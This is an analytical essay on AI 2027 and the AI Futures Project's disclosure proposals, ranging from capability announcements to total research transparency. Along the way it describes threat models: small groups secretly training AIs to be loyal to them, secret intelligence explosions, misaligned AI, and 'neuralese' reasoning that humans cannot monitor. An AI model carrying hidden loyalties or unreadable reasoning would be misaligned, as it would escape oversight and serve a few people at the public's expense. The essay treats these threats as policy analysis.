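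In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gets its alignment problem under control, but by November 2027 a few of the people in charge are fantasising about taking over the world. A small group of executives and security staff could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to them, and the AIs could pass this loyalty on to their successors. Nobody tries it, because some of the people who could are not sociopaths and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The alignment team can also read the AIs' reasoning, which makes secret loyalties harder to hide.

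The Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, then sets rules for itself. The full committee must approve changes to the AIs' specification, and members can read the records of one another's conversations with the AIs. In the 2028 election the committee gives both major parties equal access to AI advice, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle if it did not. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President mentions a group of experts but gives no details. By 2029 even the richest tycoons rank below the few people who control the AIs. The committee saves the world in this ending but keeps control of it, and the public has to hope that its members go on restraining one another.

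One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project essay argued that disclosure would not prevent a concentration of power, because whoever decides the goals of a superintelligent AI before it exists will hold the power afterwards. That would be the developers if they keep quiet, or the President if they tell him or her. If they go public and try to set up a democratic process, the commenter argued, the government may take over the process, or it may produce a more or less random result, because nobody has a reliable way of combining the preferences of all humanity.

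In the essay, Kokotajlo makes the more modest claim that a takeover by a tiny group becomes less likely if the rest of society knows more about what is happening. That is plausible for a plot that depends on surprise. But a company could publish every test result and still be the only one with a superintelligent AI, so disclosure alone would not give anyone else a share of its power.

The team's later work deals with this more directly. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only one month behind going into 2027, so no single company dominates as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries. Under the accompanying transparency plan, developers would publish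 their core algorithms to help others catch up, and a public record of each model's training would make secret loyalties much harder to hide. These measures address the commenter's point better than the 2025 essay did, but they go far beyond telling the public what a company's systems can do.

### Premise 6: publicity costs little

Kokotajlo once feared that announcing an AGI milestone would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects China's government to know what is happening through spying and hacking, even if it does not have the weights or code. If a company published its capabilities and safety case, China would mostly learn things it already knew or things that would not help it go faster. He accepts that openness would let some bad actors find things out sooner, but thinks project leaders and the White House will tend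 to exaggerate this drawback.

Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that American companies probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so disclosure could tell them a lot they did not know. It could also help developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One commenter thought that internal test results, access for outside researchers and employees' public remarks would together greatly speed up other developers by showing which lines of research work and helping rivals raise very large investments. Rivals could also use distillation, training a model to imitate the outputs of a better one.

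Another commenter replied that this explains why no company would want to disclose on its own. A rule that applied to every company would change the whole field, so the question is whether American companies would spend more on safety if their domestic rivals were further behind. This commenter suspected that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening. The public does not react because, without credible sources, people can easily dismiss the claims as hype.

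The first commenter found the point about safety spending persuasive but still had doubts. More sharing might speed up the whole field, or it might slow it down by making companies less willing to invest in research they could not keep secret. The companies that guard their secrets best may also be the most careful, in which case disclosure would help reckless companies at the expense of careful ones. The commenter estimated a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would make safety spending worse.

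The AI 2027 team has since accepted that a strong form of openness would give away a lot. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, the proposal to make nearly all frontier AI research public while keeping the weights secure. About 47 per cent would leak if researchers worked inside a secure boundary but could come and go, while auditors sent out redacted reports. Most of that leakage would come from the researchers themselves, according to the plan. If nobody inside could leave or communicate, the figure would fall to about 14 per cent. The plan describes these estimates as very rough and not the work of security experts. If they are roughly right, even strict arrangements would leak, and total transparency would leak about 20 percentage points more than the arrangement that lets researchers come and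 go.

The plan counts the help to rivals as a benefit because it would keep any one company from pulling ahead and give companies less reason to race for new algorithms. However, under the plan, the United States and China have already agreed to limit the pace of progress. Without such an agreement, a company that caught up by reading its rival's research could use it to go faster. Kokotajlo's essay asks for much less disclosure, so rivals would learn much less, but he had no such treaty to rely on.

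### The Manhattan Project analogy

Kokotajlo sums up premise 6 by comparison with the Manhattan Project, which managed to hide from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He adds that it hid from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding.

Robert Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that it was constantly difficult to get money from Congress while keeping the project secret. The Secretary had spoken to the Speaker of the House and other leaders about a year earlier. Members of two House subcommittees had heard about the project in general terms in closed sessions. One of them learned that it had already cost $1.2 billion, but officials declined to answer several other questions.

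Other members learned less. The War Department refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit the site at Pasco, Washington. Patterson also persuaded Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who had heard stories of waste, not to visit the project. By February 1945 Engel was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he believed would satisfy him for the time being.

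Kokotajlo is right that most of Congress didn't know about the bomb, but its leaders knew and helped keep the secret. The reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that in 1944 they put $800 million for the bomb into a spending bill under the words "expediting production", and that only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. When one of them told a journalist, the Speaker persuaded the journalist not to write about it. Truman learned about the bomb only later, and still needed a briefing after serving as Vice President, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018).

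This history supports premises 2 and 3 better than Kokotajlo's short version does. Patterson counted 120,000 people working at the project's sites, and members of Congress heard a lot about it from their constituents. They knew that something large and expensive was going on but could not find out officially what it was. An AI company could likewise keep its work secret even though everyone knows its name and can see its enormous data centres. The few leaders who did know about the project protected it politically, much as Kokotajlo expects the President to do for an AGI project. But a world war and press censorship also helped the Manhattan Project, and a private company selling products in peacetime has neither.

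The Soviet half of the comparison is also sound. Los Alamos National Laboratory names four spies who worked there during the war and contributed to the Soviet success: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, whose part became known only in 2019. *Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 believed they had kept any substantial information from foreign spies. The leaders of a secret AI project could make the same mistake about China.

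But the spying also did great damage. The historian John Earl Haynes says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* that it taught the Soviets what worked and what did not, so they could avoid repeating the Americans' failed approaches. They would have built a bomb eventually, but the spies let them do it at a fraction of the cost and time. The LessWrong commenters fear that disclosure would help competitors in the same way. Kokotajlo can reply that Fuchs passed on technical knowledge, whereas his own proposal is for companies to publish test results and safety arguments. The reply works only if a company can describe what its AI does, and why it believes the AI is safe, without revealing much about how it built the AI.

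One commenter also questioned whether the spies' behaviour shows how insiders in general would act. In this commenter's view, some of the scientists and engineers wanted to prevent any single country from dictating to the rest. Helping a rival power achieved this, whereas telling Congress would not have. A secret reaching Moscow is therefore a poor guide to whether insiders would also take it to the public.

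### Which premises the conclusion needs

The claim that secret development is dangerous does not depend on every premise. Premise 1 makes the problem urgent, but training AGI in secret would be no safer in 2040 than in 2028. The claim also holds if premise 2 is false and companies cannot keep AGI secret. Kokotajlo wants chief executives to say that a secret intelligence explosion may not be possible, but that if it is, carrying one out would be wrong. That statement would still be true, though a disclosure rule would be less useful.

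Premises 4 and 5 can each support the argument without the other, because one covers a misaligned AI and the other an aligned one. A reader who shares Barak's confidence about alignment still has to worry about who controls the AI. Kokotajlo only has to show that the combined chance of misalignment and of someone abusing an aligned system is too high to leave to a small group, not that misalignment is the most likely outcome.

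Premise 3 is the one essential premise, because both dangers arise because only a few people know about the work and make the decisions. Governments could also make this premise false more easily than the others without informing the public, by placing many experts with security clearances inside the companies and giving them the power to stop a project. The case for telling the public therefore depends on whether these experts would get full access, and whether anyone would act on their warnings if the public never heard them.

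Premise 6 matters only for the further claim that companies should have to disclose. A weaker version is enough for that claim, namely that publicity prevents more harm than it causes. This seems likely for test results and safety cases, since they reveal little about how to build the system. It is much less clear for algorithms, at least until the leading countries have agreed to slow down.

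## What the authors want companies to disclose

Since 2024, members of the AI 2027 team and people close to them have published four sets of proposals for reducing secrecy in AI development. The most modest would have a company announce that it had reached an important capability. The most ambitious would have it publish almost everything except its models' weights. The proposals differ enormously in how much a company would have to give up, so evidence that justifies an announcement may be far too weak to justify opening the company's research to its rivals.

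### October 2024: announcing a capability

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he called for more transparency from the leading AI companies, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*. He and Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, proposed specific measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models. Ball and Kokotajlo still disagreed about the bill when they wrote the article, but they agreed that outsiders knew too little about what the companies were building.

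A few large companies were doing more and more of the leading research and rarely publishing it. All of them said that AI policy should come from democratic deliberation. Ball and Kokotajlo reply that people cannot deliberate about systems they know nothing about. An uninformed public might pass harmful laws, or fail to act when it should. They add that if only a company and the top of the American government knew about a world-changing system, that imbalance of power would be incompatible with a republican form of government.

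They propose four measures:

1. A company should tell the public when it first observes that it has reached a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. It would disclose only that it has the capability, not how it got there. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
2. A company should publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done.
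3. A company should publish its safety cases, with redactions where necessary. No regulator would have to approve them. Scientists and the public would be able to evaluate them and offer feedback.
4. Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks should have legal protection. The final version of SB 1047 would be the starting point.

Legislators could require these measures or companies could adopt them voluntarily, and Ball and Kokotajlo think each would be useful without the others.

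The duty to announce begins when a company observes a capability, whether or not it releases the model, so the duty covers internal deployment. It could shorten the disclosure lag without changing the release lag. However, it depends on the company's own list of capability milestones, the defined levels of ability that a safety plan or a law treats as significant. If the plan did not count automated AI research as a milestone, or set the threshold very high, the company would not have to announce it. The article also gives no deadline for the announcement.

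If the announcement did not name the company, it would be less useful to rivals, who would not know whose staff to poach or whose methods to copy. But the public would not know which company to question and could not match the announcement to a safety case.

Ball and Kokotajlo give three reasons for publishing training goals. First, users could tell faults from intended behaviour, and researchers could collect and study the faults. Second, more readers would find more problems in the documents, as they do in open-source code. Third, and most importantly, people have a democratic right to know what principles powerful AIs are learning to follow. But publishing the goals would not let outsiders check that they are the real ones. A company that wanted to give its model a secret loyalty could leave it out of the document.

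### April 2025: continuous results and access to the models

In the AI Futures Project essay on training AGI in secret, Kokotajlo asked for a public promise from chief executives, as well as voluntary commitments, regulations or executive orders that a company would have to break to train AGI secretly. He gave three examples of what companies might commit to.

Companies could agree to post a public leaderboard of their best internal results on every capability of interest once their models reached certain scores on certain benchmarks. Kokotajlo does not specify which scores or benchmarks. The leaderboard would cover unreleased models, and outsiders could watch the scores rise over time instead of hearing only once that a company had passed a milestone.

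Companies could also give at least ten thousand outside researchers, such as academics, access to every model still in use internally. The researchers would do red teaming and alignment research by sending requests to the models on the company's servers, under heavy monitoring. OpenBrain has ten alignment researchers in its silo, so this would be a thousandfold increase in the number of people examining the models. It would also make secrecy about a model's abilities practically impossible, since nobody could expect ten thousand academics to keep quiet. But the researchers would see only how a model responds to their requests, not how the company trained it.

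His third example is a safety case, with supporting documents, that the company keeps up to date and opens to public comment. The company would encourage its employees to post their own opinions of it on social media, including critical ones, without asking for approval. This goes well beyond the whistleblower protections of 2024, which cover employees who report a violation of the law or an extreme risk, but not those who simply think an argument in the safety case is weak.

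Kokotajlo's 2025 list adds to the measures he had proposed with Ball, which he still recommended. He called the list his "current stab" at a policy.

### December 2025: informing the government

The next set of priorities published on the AI Futures Project's blog contained no duty to inform the public. Nick Marsh wrote it as a guest post, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, in December 2025. It was not the project's official position, though most of the staff tentatively agreed with it.

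Marsh thinks the American government must first understand what is happening. He says only a handful of people across its three branches do, and warns that much AGI development already takes place in secret. Unless the government establishes oversight soon, it may lose track of how advanced the best systems are. He proposes a small joint committee of Congress, perhaps limited to two years, with its own expert staff. It could hold hearings, subpoena company leaders, and handle confidential and classified information.

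In AI 2027, OpenBrain's silo includes nobody from Congress, so a committee like this would spread the knowledge to another branch of government and to both parties. It would not necessarily end the disclosure lag, because members would have to keep secret what they learned in closed sessions, as the few legislators who knew about the atomic bomb did.

Marsh's other priority is to prepare for an agreement with China. He suggests that the two countries begin by showing each other their AI progress and verifying what happens in each other's large data centres. To make this possible, the United States would build a registry of advanced AI chips, recording where each one is and who owns it. It would also develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. The government could then enforce an agreement without unplugging the chips. Companies would lobby hard against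 unplugging them because they would lose their main source of revenue.

Marsh is less sure about better security. Data centres that could resist foreign governments would make it much harder to steal a model's weights. But they would also make AI progress less visible, which would make a secret intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, more likely. He says "bad security is kind of like transparency". A policy that protects the weights may therefore have to require companies to publish more, to make up for the lost visibility.

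### July 2026: opening the research itself

The AI Futures Project presents a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario's transparency supplement contains the most radical of the disclosure proposals.

The supplement begins with three requirements for any arrangement. The two governments must be able to verify their agreement without trusting each other. The weights must be safe from foreign spies. And the public must keep access to frontier models, because people learn much more from using a model than from reading about its test results.

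The supplement then compares four arrangements. The leak figures in the table are the supplement's very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would escape. The leaks would mainly benefit covert projects, which are secret AI programmes that break the agreement.

| Arrangement | Who can examine the research | New training runs | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
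| Total research transparency | Anyone | Allowed | About 67 per cent |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a security boundary; outsiders may get redacted reports | Allowed | About 47 per cent |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave or send information out | Allowed | About 14 per cent |
| Shut it all down | Nobody, because large-scale AI research stops | Banned | No estimate, because there would be no new algorithms to leak |

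Even if companies published nearly all their research, only 67 per cent would leak. The figure depends partly on how much progress comes from ideas, such as a better network design, and how much comes from very large datasets. Total research transparency would make the ideas public, but a significant part of the training data would stay inside the companies.

Filtered transparency leaks less information, but still a lot, because researchers can go home remembering the algorithms. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping the researchers inside. People outside then have to rely almost entirely on the auditors inside to judge safety. A shutdown is part of a separate plan, although in the AI 2040 story most large-scale research does stop for about six months in 2029.

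The authors recommend total research transparency. Under their plan, tech companies would still own their data centres, but would do their research on special campuses monitored by American and Chinese auditors. Other data centres could only run approved models for customers. On the research campuses, a closed database would hold the weights and other sensitive material, and no human could look at it directly, not even the companies' own researchers. Another database would hold the code, the models' written reasoning and nearly everything else. Anyone could request information from it, and whatever left the campus would also go into a free public archive.

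A limit of about one megabyte per second on all outgoing information would protect a model's weights, which AI 2027 describes as a file of several terabytes. At that rate, a 5-terabyte file would take about 58 days to send, even using the entire connection. The limit would not protect an algorithm, because its description is small enough to send in moments. People would bid for the limited capacity at auction.

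Members of the public could also buy computing time on the campuses. With the same access as the companies' researchers, they could run experiments on partly trained models and monitor training. The ten thousand academics of 2025 could have questioned a model only after the company had started using it.

### Why the demands grew

In 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo said companies would not have to reveal how they had achieved a capability. By 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues wanted companies to publish that information. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published in July 2026, Kokotajlo listed total research transparency as the second principle of Plan A, after buying time, and objected to AI projects keeping secrets for competitive reasons.

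One reason for going further is that an announcement alerts people to a possible danger without giving them the means to judge it. Access to the model lets them look for faults, but they can't judge whether a training method is safe without knowing what it is. The supplement recommends total research transparency mainly because its authors fear that governments and companies will make bad decisions even after agreeing to slow down. Their second most important reason is that publicity would make it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power, for instance by giving a model a secret loyalty that its published goals leave out.

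The supplement also argues that openness would weaken the incentive to race. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable English so that humans can monitor them. But each company has a reason to study "neuralese", a form of reasoning that humans cannot read, because a rival might otherwise gain an advantage from it first. If all research were public, any company that made neuralese work would immediately share the advantage with its competitors, so it would have made its models harder to monitor without gaining a lead. If only government auditors saw the research, the company could keep the advantage and would have an incentive to persuade the auditors that neuralese was less dangerous than it sounds.

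Disclosure would also make rules easier to enforce. A company that wanted to cheat might outwit a few overworked auditors, but it would struggle to predict what thousands of outsiders might look for in its records. The METR evaluator whose essay appeared on the blog Planned Obsolescence adds that the rules could then be fairly vague. For instance, several companies say they do not want to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning. Nobody would need to define "too much" precisely in advance if informed outsiders, including rivals' researchers, could see what a company was doing and object at once.

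The biggest difference, though, is the agreement with China, which Kokotajlo's 2024 and 2025 proposals did not assume. The supplement accepts that algorithms will leak, and its main proposal is to slow the discovery of new ones so there is less to leak.

The supplement concedes several drawbacks. One is the incentive to avoid embarrassing research into a model's misbehaviour, which it calls "safety theater". The 2024 proposal has a weaker form of this problem, because a company can delay announcing a capability by not testing for it. The leading companies and much of the executive branch would also probably oppose total research transparency, because the companies would lose their main advantage over competitors and officials generally dislike giving information to geopolitical rivals.

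The size of the leakage problem is uncertain. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent for possible covert projects. *additional research for plan a* says that team members had different intuitions about such projects and remain substantially uncertain. If covert projects could do a lot with few chips and published algorithms, the case for algorithmic security would be stronger. The supplement treats this as the main trade-off and concludes that bad regulation is the greater danger.

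Plan A would also involve governments much more deeply in AI. *Our Response to Seb Krier on Plan A* accepts that this is a real disadvantage for anyone who expects governments to use the power badly. The METR evaluator would like total research transparency, but says it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China. The evaluator therefore expects a more limited system in practice, based on outside auditors.

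### How far the proposals depend on AI 2027

Ball and Kokotajlo published their four measures in TIME in 2024, about six months before AI 2027 appeared, so the proposals cannot be conclusions from the finished story. In a note on the scenario's slowdown ending, the AI Futures Project says that its real recommendations will differ greatly from the events of the story and links to the TIME op-ed as "a taste" of them.

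The TIME article and AI 2027 may come from the same beliefs. Kokotajlo already had his secrecy essay in draft when he wrote the article with Ball. The article warns that a company could build a world-changing system almost entirely in secret, and AI 2027 later turned that worry into a plot. Because Kokotajlo was a lead author of both, the plot is not independent evidence for the worry.

Ball's support is better evidence that the proposals do not depend on the story's dates. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, he guesses that AI systems able to transform civilisation will first appear between 2029 and 2035. He would not be very surprised if they came much sooner, or surprised at all if they came much later. In the TIME article, he and Kokotajlo describe forecasts ranging from an effect like that of word processing to the arrival of AGI, and say they are deeply uncertain which is right. So people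 who disagreed about SB 1047 and about timing could still agree on these measures. But both men took AGI seriously, so their agreement is weaker evidence that someone who expects AI to matter only as much as word processing should want the rules.

The 2025 list relies more on AI 2027. Kokotajlo says his essay will make more sense to people who have read the scenario, and he refers readers to its two endings for examples of how secret development might lead to a misaligned AI or a seizure of power. But he argues for each danger separately, and someone could accept his arguments without believing the scenario. Total research transparency depends on many more assumptions about the future, including an agreement between the United States and China, though these come from AI 2040, not AI 2027.

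### Whether a story can justify a legal duty

The authors meant AI 2027 as a forecast, "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, they say they are not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope what they depict does not happen. But readers who compare the catastrophic race with the hopeful slowdown will probably form opinions about policy.

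There is good reason not to base a law on such a story. Each added detail often makes a story more convincing, but also makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole plot has only about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI 2027 was the future that seemed most likely to his team, but that the real one would probably differ from it in many ways.

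AI 2027 treats April 2027 as the last point at which its story is anywhere close to a robust prediction. By then OpenBrain has a superhuman coder and China has stolen a model, but the alarming evidence about Agent-4 and the leak are still months away. A legislator who wanted a disclosure law because of the leaked memo would be relying on one of the most speculative parts of the plot. Another writer could invent an equally detailed story in which a public announcement causes a panic and makes everyone less careful.

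Some critics reject the forecast altogether. One expert, quoted in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), said it did not seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, argues that stories like this are practically marketing for the AI companies because they help the companies raise money, and notes that their talking points have spread to Washington. He also wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027, and that even Kokotajlo had come to doubt it would arrive this decade. However, in their update of 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The team keeps changing its dates, and in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reminded readers that he and his colleagues had promised to revise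 them in both directions. A law would be poorly justified if the need for it depended on the latest revision.

A disclosure rule can be worth having even if the story is unlikely. Its value depends on three steps rather than all ten: a company builds a system that matters, it keeps quiet about the system for months, and outsiders would do something useful if they knew. As an illustration, if each step had an 80 per cent chance, the combined chance would be about 51 per cent. Doubts about the details of AI 2027 therefore do not count equally against the rule.

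A cheap rule can also be worthwhile at much lower odds. Roughly, it is worth having when p × B is greater than C, where p is the probability that the danger it addresses will arise, B is the harm it would then prevent, and C is its cost. Suppose that announcing capabilities cost the industry $50 million and that the chance of a dangerous secret was 5 per cent. The rule would be worth having if it prevented more than $1 billion of harm on average whenever there was such a secret, which is a low bar for a technology that might cause a catastrophe. Ball and Kokotajlo make a similar point when they call transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation.

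Other writers on AI policy reason in the same way. *Radical Optionality* recommends measures that would prepare the government for transformative AI while placing negligible burdens on companies, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that frontier companies publicly share information about trends and risks in automating their own research. It argues that outside experts could then model future developments and governments could respond better. The information would be useful even if automation turned out to be slow, because it would show people that they had less to fear.

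This reasoning still needs a believable estimate of p, or it would support a low-burden rule against any disaster someone could imagine. The story can't provide that estimate because its authors chose what happens in it. Measurements of real companies are a better source. METR found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. This makes it much more plausible that a company could gain a large and important lead in private, but it doesn't show that a company would hide the lead.

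B is uncertain too, because an announcement prevents harm only if someone acts on it. C includes paperwork, but also the risk that companies will test less in order to have less to announce, or that rivals will cut corners to catch up. Either response could make the rule do more harm than good. These risks seem modest for a brief statement that a company has reached a milestone, especially if legislators require the tests as well as the announcement. They are greater for a leaderboard that shows rivals how far behind they are.

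The case for total research transparency cannot rest on low cost. If transparency cost $1 trillion in lost intellectual property and strategic advantage, then with the same 5 per cent chance of danger, it would have to prevent more than $20 trillion of harm whenever the danger arose. The authors think the possible harm is larger, since they fear human extinction and permanent dictatorship. But they would have to show that the danger is real, that publishing the research would do much to prevent it, and that covert projects would not use the published algorithms to cause the same disaster.

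The project examines such claims by writing another scenario. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) explains that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better. The exercise can reveal problems. For example, anyone who describes a day on a research campus in detail has to decide how much information may leave it, and will notice that the researchers can memorise algorithms. But when a proposal survives the exercise, that is weaker evidence that it would work, because its supporters usually write the scenario themselves.

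The blog post *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026) describes the scenario as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI 2040 is deliberately a bit optimistic about the government's choices and assumes that the government does what his team recommends. The scenario can therefore help readers judge whether total research transparency would work if governments adopted it, but not whether they would adopt it.

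## The objection that companies release models too fast to keep them secret

In AI 2027, OpenBrain can keep its superhuman coder to itself for four months because no American rival has anything as good. Some critics think real companies will be too evenly matched for that. If several companies have similar models, any company that withholds its best one will lose customers to the others, so the public will always have something close to the best AI in existence. If they are right, a law requiring companies to disclose what their internal models can do would be unnecessary.

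### Why competitors release their models

Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who thought AI 2027's dates were too early, makes the economic case in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). He argues that if two companies have models of similar ability, the one that releases its model will gain market share, public attention and resources, and can still use the model for its own research. The company that holds back gives up these gains and gets little in return, because its rival's researchers have a model about as good.

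Companies need the income to buy chips for research. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing power. A company in that position would find it hard to stop selling AI. Investors might be reluctant to cover the shortfall if rivals were taking its customers.

Barak forecasts frequent releases with small steps between them. If he is right, a company that keeps its newest version secret hides little, and outsiders can judge that version fairly well from the one before it.

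The AI safety researcher Max Harms objects to the idea of OpenBrain itself. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others are close together, and that it is very wrong to picture one front-runner with its competitors at least three months behind. He acknowledges that AI 2027 predicts a wider gap once the leader's models speed up its research, but he thinks "slipstream" effects will help the others keep up. Researchers take their knowledge to new employers or talk to one another at parties, and companies publish results and steal secrets. He adds that OpenAI was once clearly ahead and no longer is.

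AI 2027 accepts that these channels exist. In May 2027, OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The government then requires security clearances, and by August it is wiretapping employees. Some rivals tighten their security too. In the story, the slipstream therefore weakens just as the leader's research speeds up. Even a strong slipstream would mostly inform other AI researchers, so rivals could stay close behind without the public learning anything.

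One of the scenario's authors replied to Harms that the team does not lump the companies together in its wargames, and that the race had turned out to be closer than he had realised. He still thought it reasonable to guess that one company would be a couple of months ahead in a few years, because of regression to the mean. That is a large concession, because AI 2027 puts the other companies 3 to 9 months behind. Regression to the mean supports his guess only if a lead of a couple of months is normal in the industry, and he gave no evidence that it is. The team's grading of the scenario later put the lead at 0 to 2 months.

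In a comment on the AI Futures Project's post, a reader of that exercise wrote that AI 2027 had led them to expect a company to keep a model like Agent-1 to itself for at least four months and make a great deal of progress in secret. Instead, the reader said, customers seemed to be getting the best coding agents only about a month late. Anthropic had released two successive versions of its Opus model 2 months and 12 days apart, and the reader doubted that it already had the second when it released the first. One of the post's authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention this. Another reader, however, believed that OpenAI had recently admitted to having a far more powerful model in-house than the one it was selling.

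The first reader admitted to speculating. Frequent releases show that a company is not holding everything back, but they do not show how long it uses each model internally before release. A company that releases a new model every two months may have used each one internally for four months, in which case it is already using the next two versions when a new one goes on sale. The author's concession also concerns a period when even the fictional OpenBrain releases its models within months, a year before the long secrecy in the story begins.

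### Competition as a safeguard

In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak does list "pure internal deployment" among the scenarios that would make AI more dangerous. In this scenario, companies keep their models for their own research to preserve a competitive edge. A company could then use a model to train new versions of itself without the testing and exposure that a release brings. Barak compares such models to the venomous golden lanceheads of Brazil's Snake Island, which evolved without contact with the outside world.

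He argues that no amount of internal testing, even by outside evaluators, can reproduce everything that happens when people use a model. His example is OpenAI's release of a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively. He also points out that an AI directing a training run larger than any before it has no example of that task in its own training, so it may make mistakes that nobody could have predicted from its earlier work.

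Barak and AI 2027 also agree about what would make secrecy likely. Barak writes that a company far ahead of the rest would be tempted to keep its best models to itself and use them to train their successors, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. He disputes that any real company will hold such a lead for long, because he expects competition to prevent it.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt the story for a different reason. Their *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, they say that AI able to do virtually everything people can do will not be developed in a laboratory. They think a developer would need a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. If so, a company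 that hid its models would lose the experience it needed to improve them, and its progress would slow even if it had no rivals.

Yet they agree with AI 2027 that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. Both sides want information about capabilities, safety methods and incidents to reach the public quickly, and think this would be useful even if AI never automates its own development. People who think a secret intelligence explosion is unlikely can therefore still support disclosure, although they should expect a disclosure rule to prevent less harm.

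Competition also has drawbacks as a safeguard. Barak warns that pressure to be first to market, combined with rare dangers that take time to appear, will leave companies investing too little in safety. A company may sell a model that seems safe and discover a serious fault too late. He wants companies to test models thoroughly before release and to be open about the models' risks and limitations. But customers reward a company for a better product, and may punish it for publishing evidence that the product is unsafe. A competing company can therefore release a model without disclosing what it knows about it.

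### Why a company might stop releasing its best model

Before Barak's essay appeared, Scott Alexander had given a reason why the incentive to release might fail. He predicted on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025 that companies would probably not release many new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather spend the resources on "exploding faster". He imagined data centres full of superintelligent AIs while the rest of the world had hardly changed and the public might not even have very good AI products.

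The main resource is computing power. In the scenario, OpenBrain in June 2027 uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 per cent for experiments. It has so much AI labour that a shortage of computing power for experiments holds its research back. Chips that serve customers could run experiments instead, so a company that sells access to its best model gives up more research progress as AI research becomes more productive.

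A company needs the money from selling AI to buy more chips, but it does not have to sell its best model. It can keep that model for research and sell an older or smaller one, as long as no rival offers anything better. OpenBrain does this for the first half of 2027.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) analyse the same incentives in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a paper from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They argue that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that could replace hundreds of them with the equivalent of tens of millions might gain far more by using its model than by selling access to it. It would also have a reason to keep the model away from its rivals, who could otherwise buy access and use it to catch up.

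At the time, AI companies were releasing models faster and faster. Stix and colleagues warn that this "may quickly flip", with companies putting all their effort into reaching AGI first. They say Safe Superintelligence already plans to work this way. The company says its one product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will not sell any models it builds before then.

Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" market partly because training a model is expensive but using it is cheap. They quote estimates of $40 million to train GPT-4 and a few cents to answer a query. This also supports Barak's case, because a leader with costs like these can quickly win most of the customers, but only by selling its model. The incentive to withhold becomes stronger than the incentive to sell when the leader expects to gain more from reaching AGI first, and believes that keeping its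 current model private will help it get there. Whether executives will believe this is a matter of judgement, and Stix and colleagues had little public evidence of how companies use their unreleased models.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* depicts the kind of competition that the critics assume. OpenBrain's rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, begin 2027 only a month behind it. In May and June, the companies' boards argue about whether to release their newest models. Some executives want more time to fix faults, and do not want to use scarce computing power to serve their most expensive model to customers. Others say that the first company to market will attract the revenue and investment they need to keep building data centres. The second group wins, much as Barak would expect, and the public gets agents that can automate a large part of software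 engineering.

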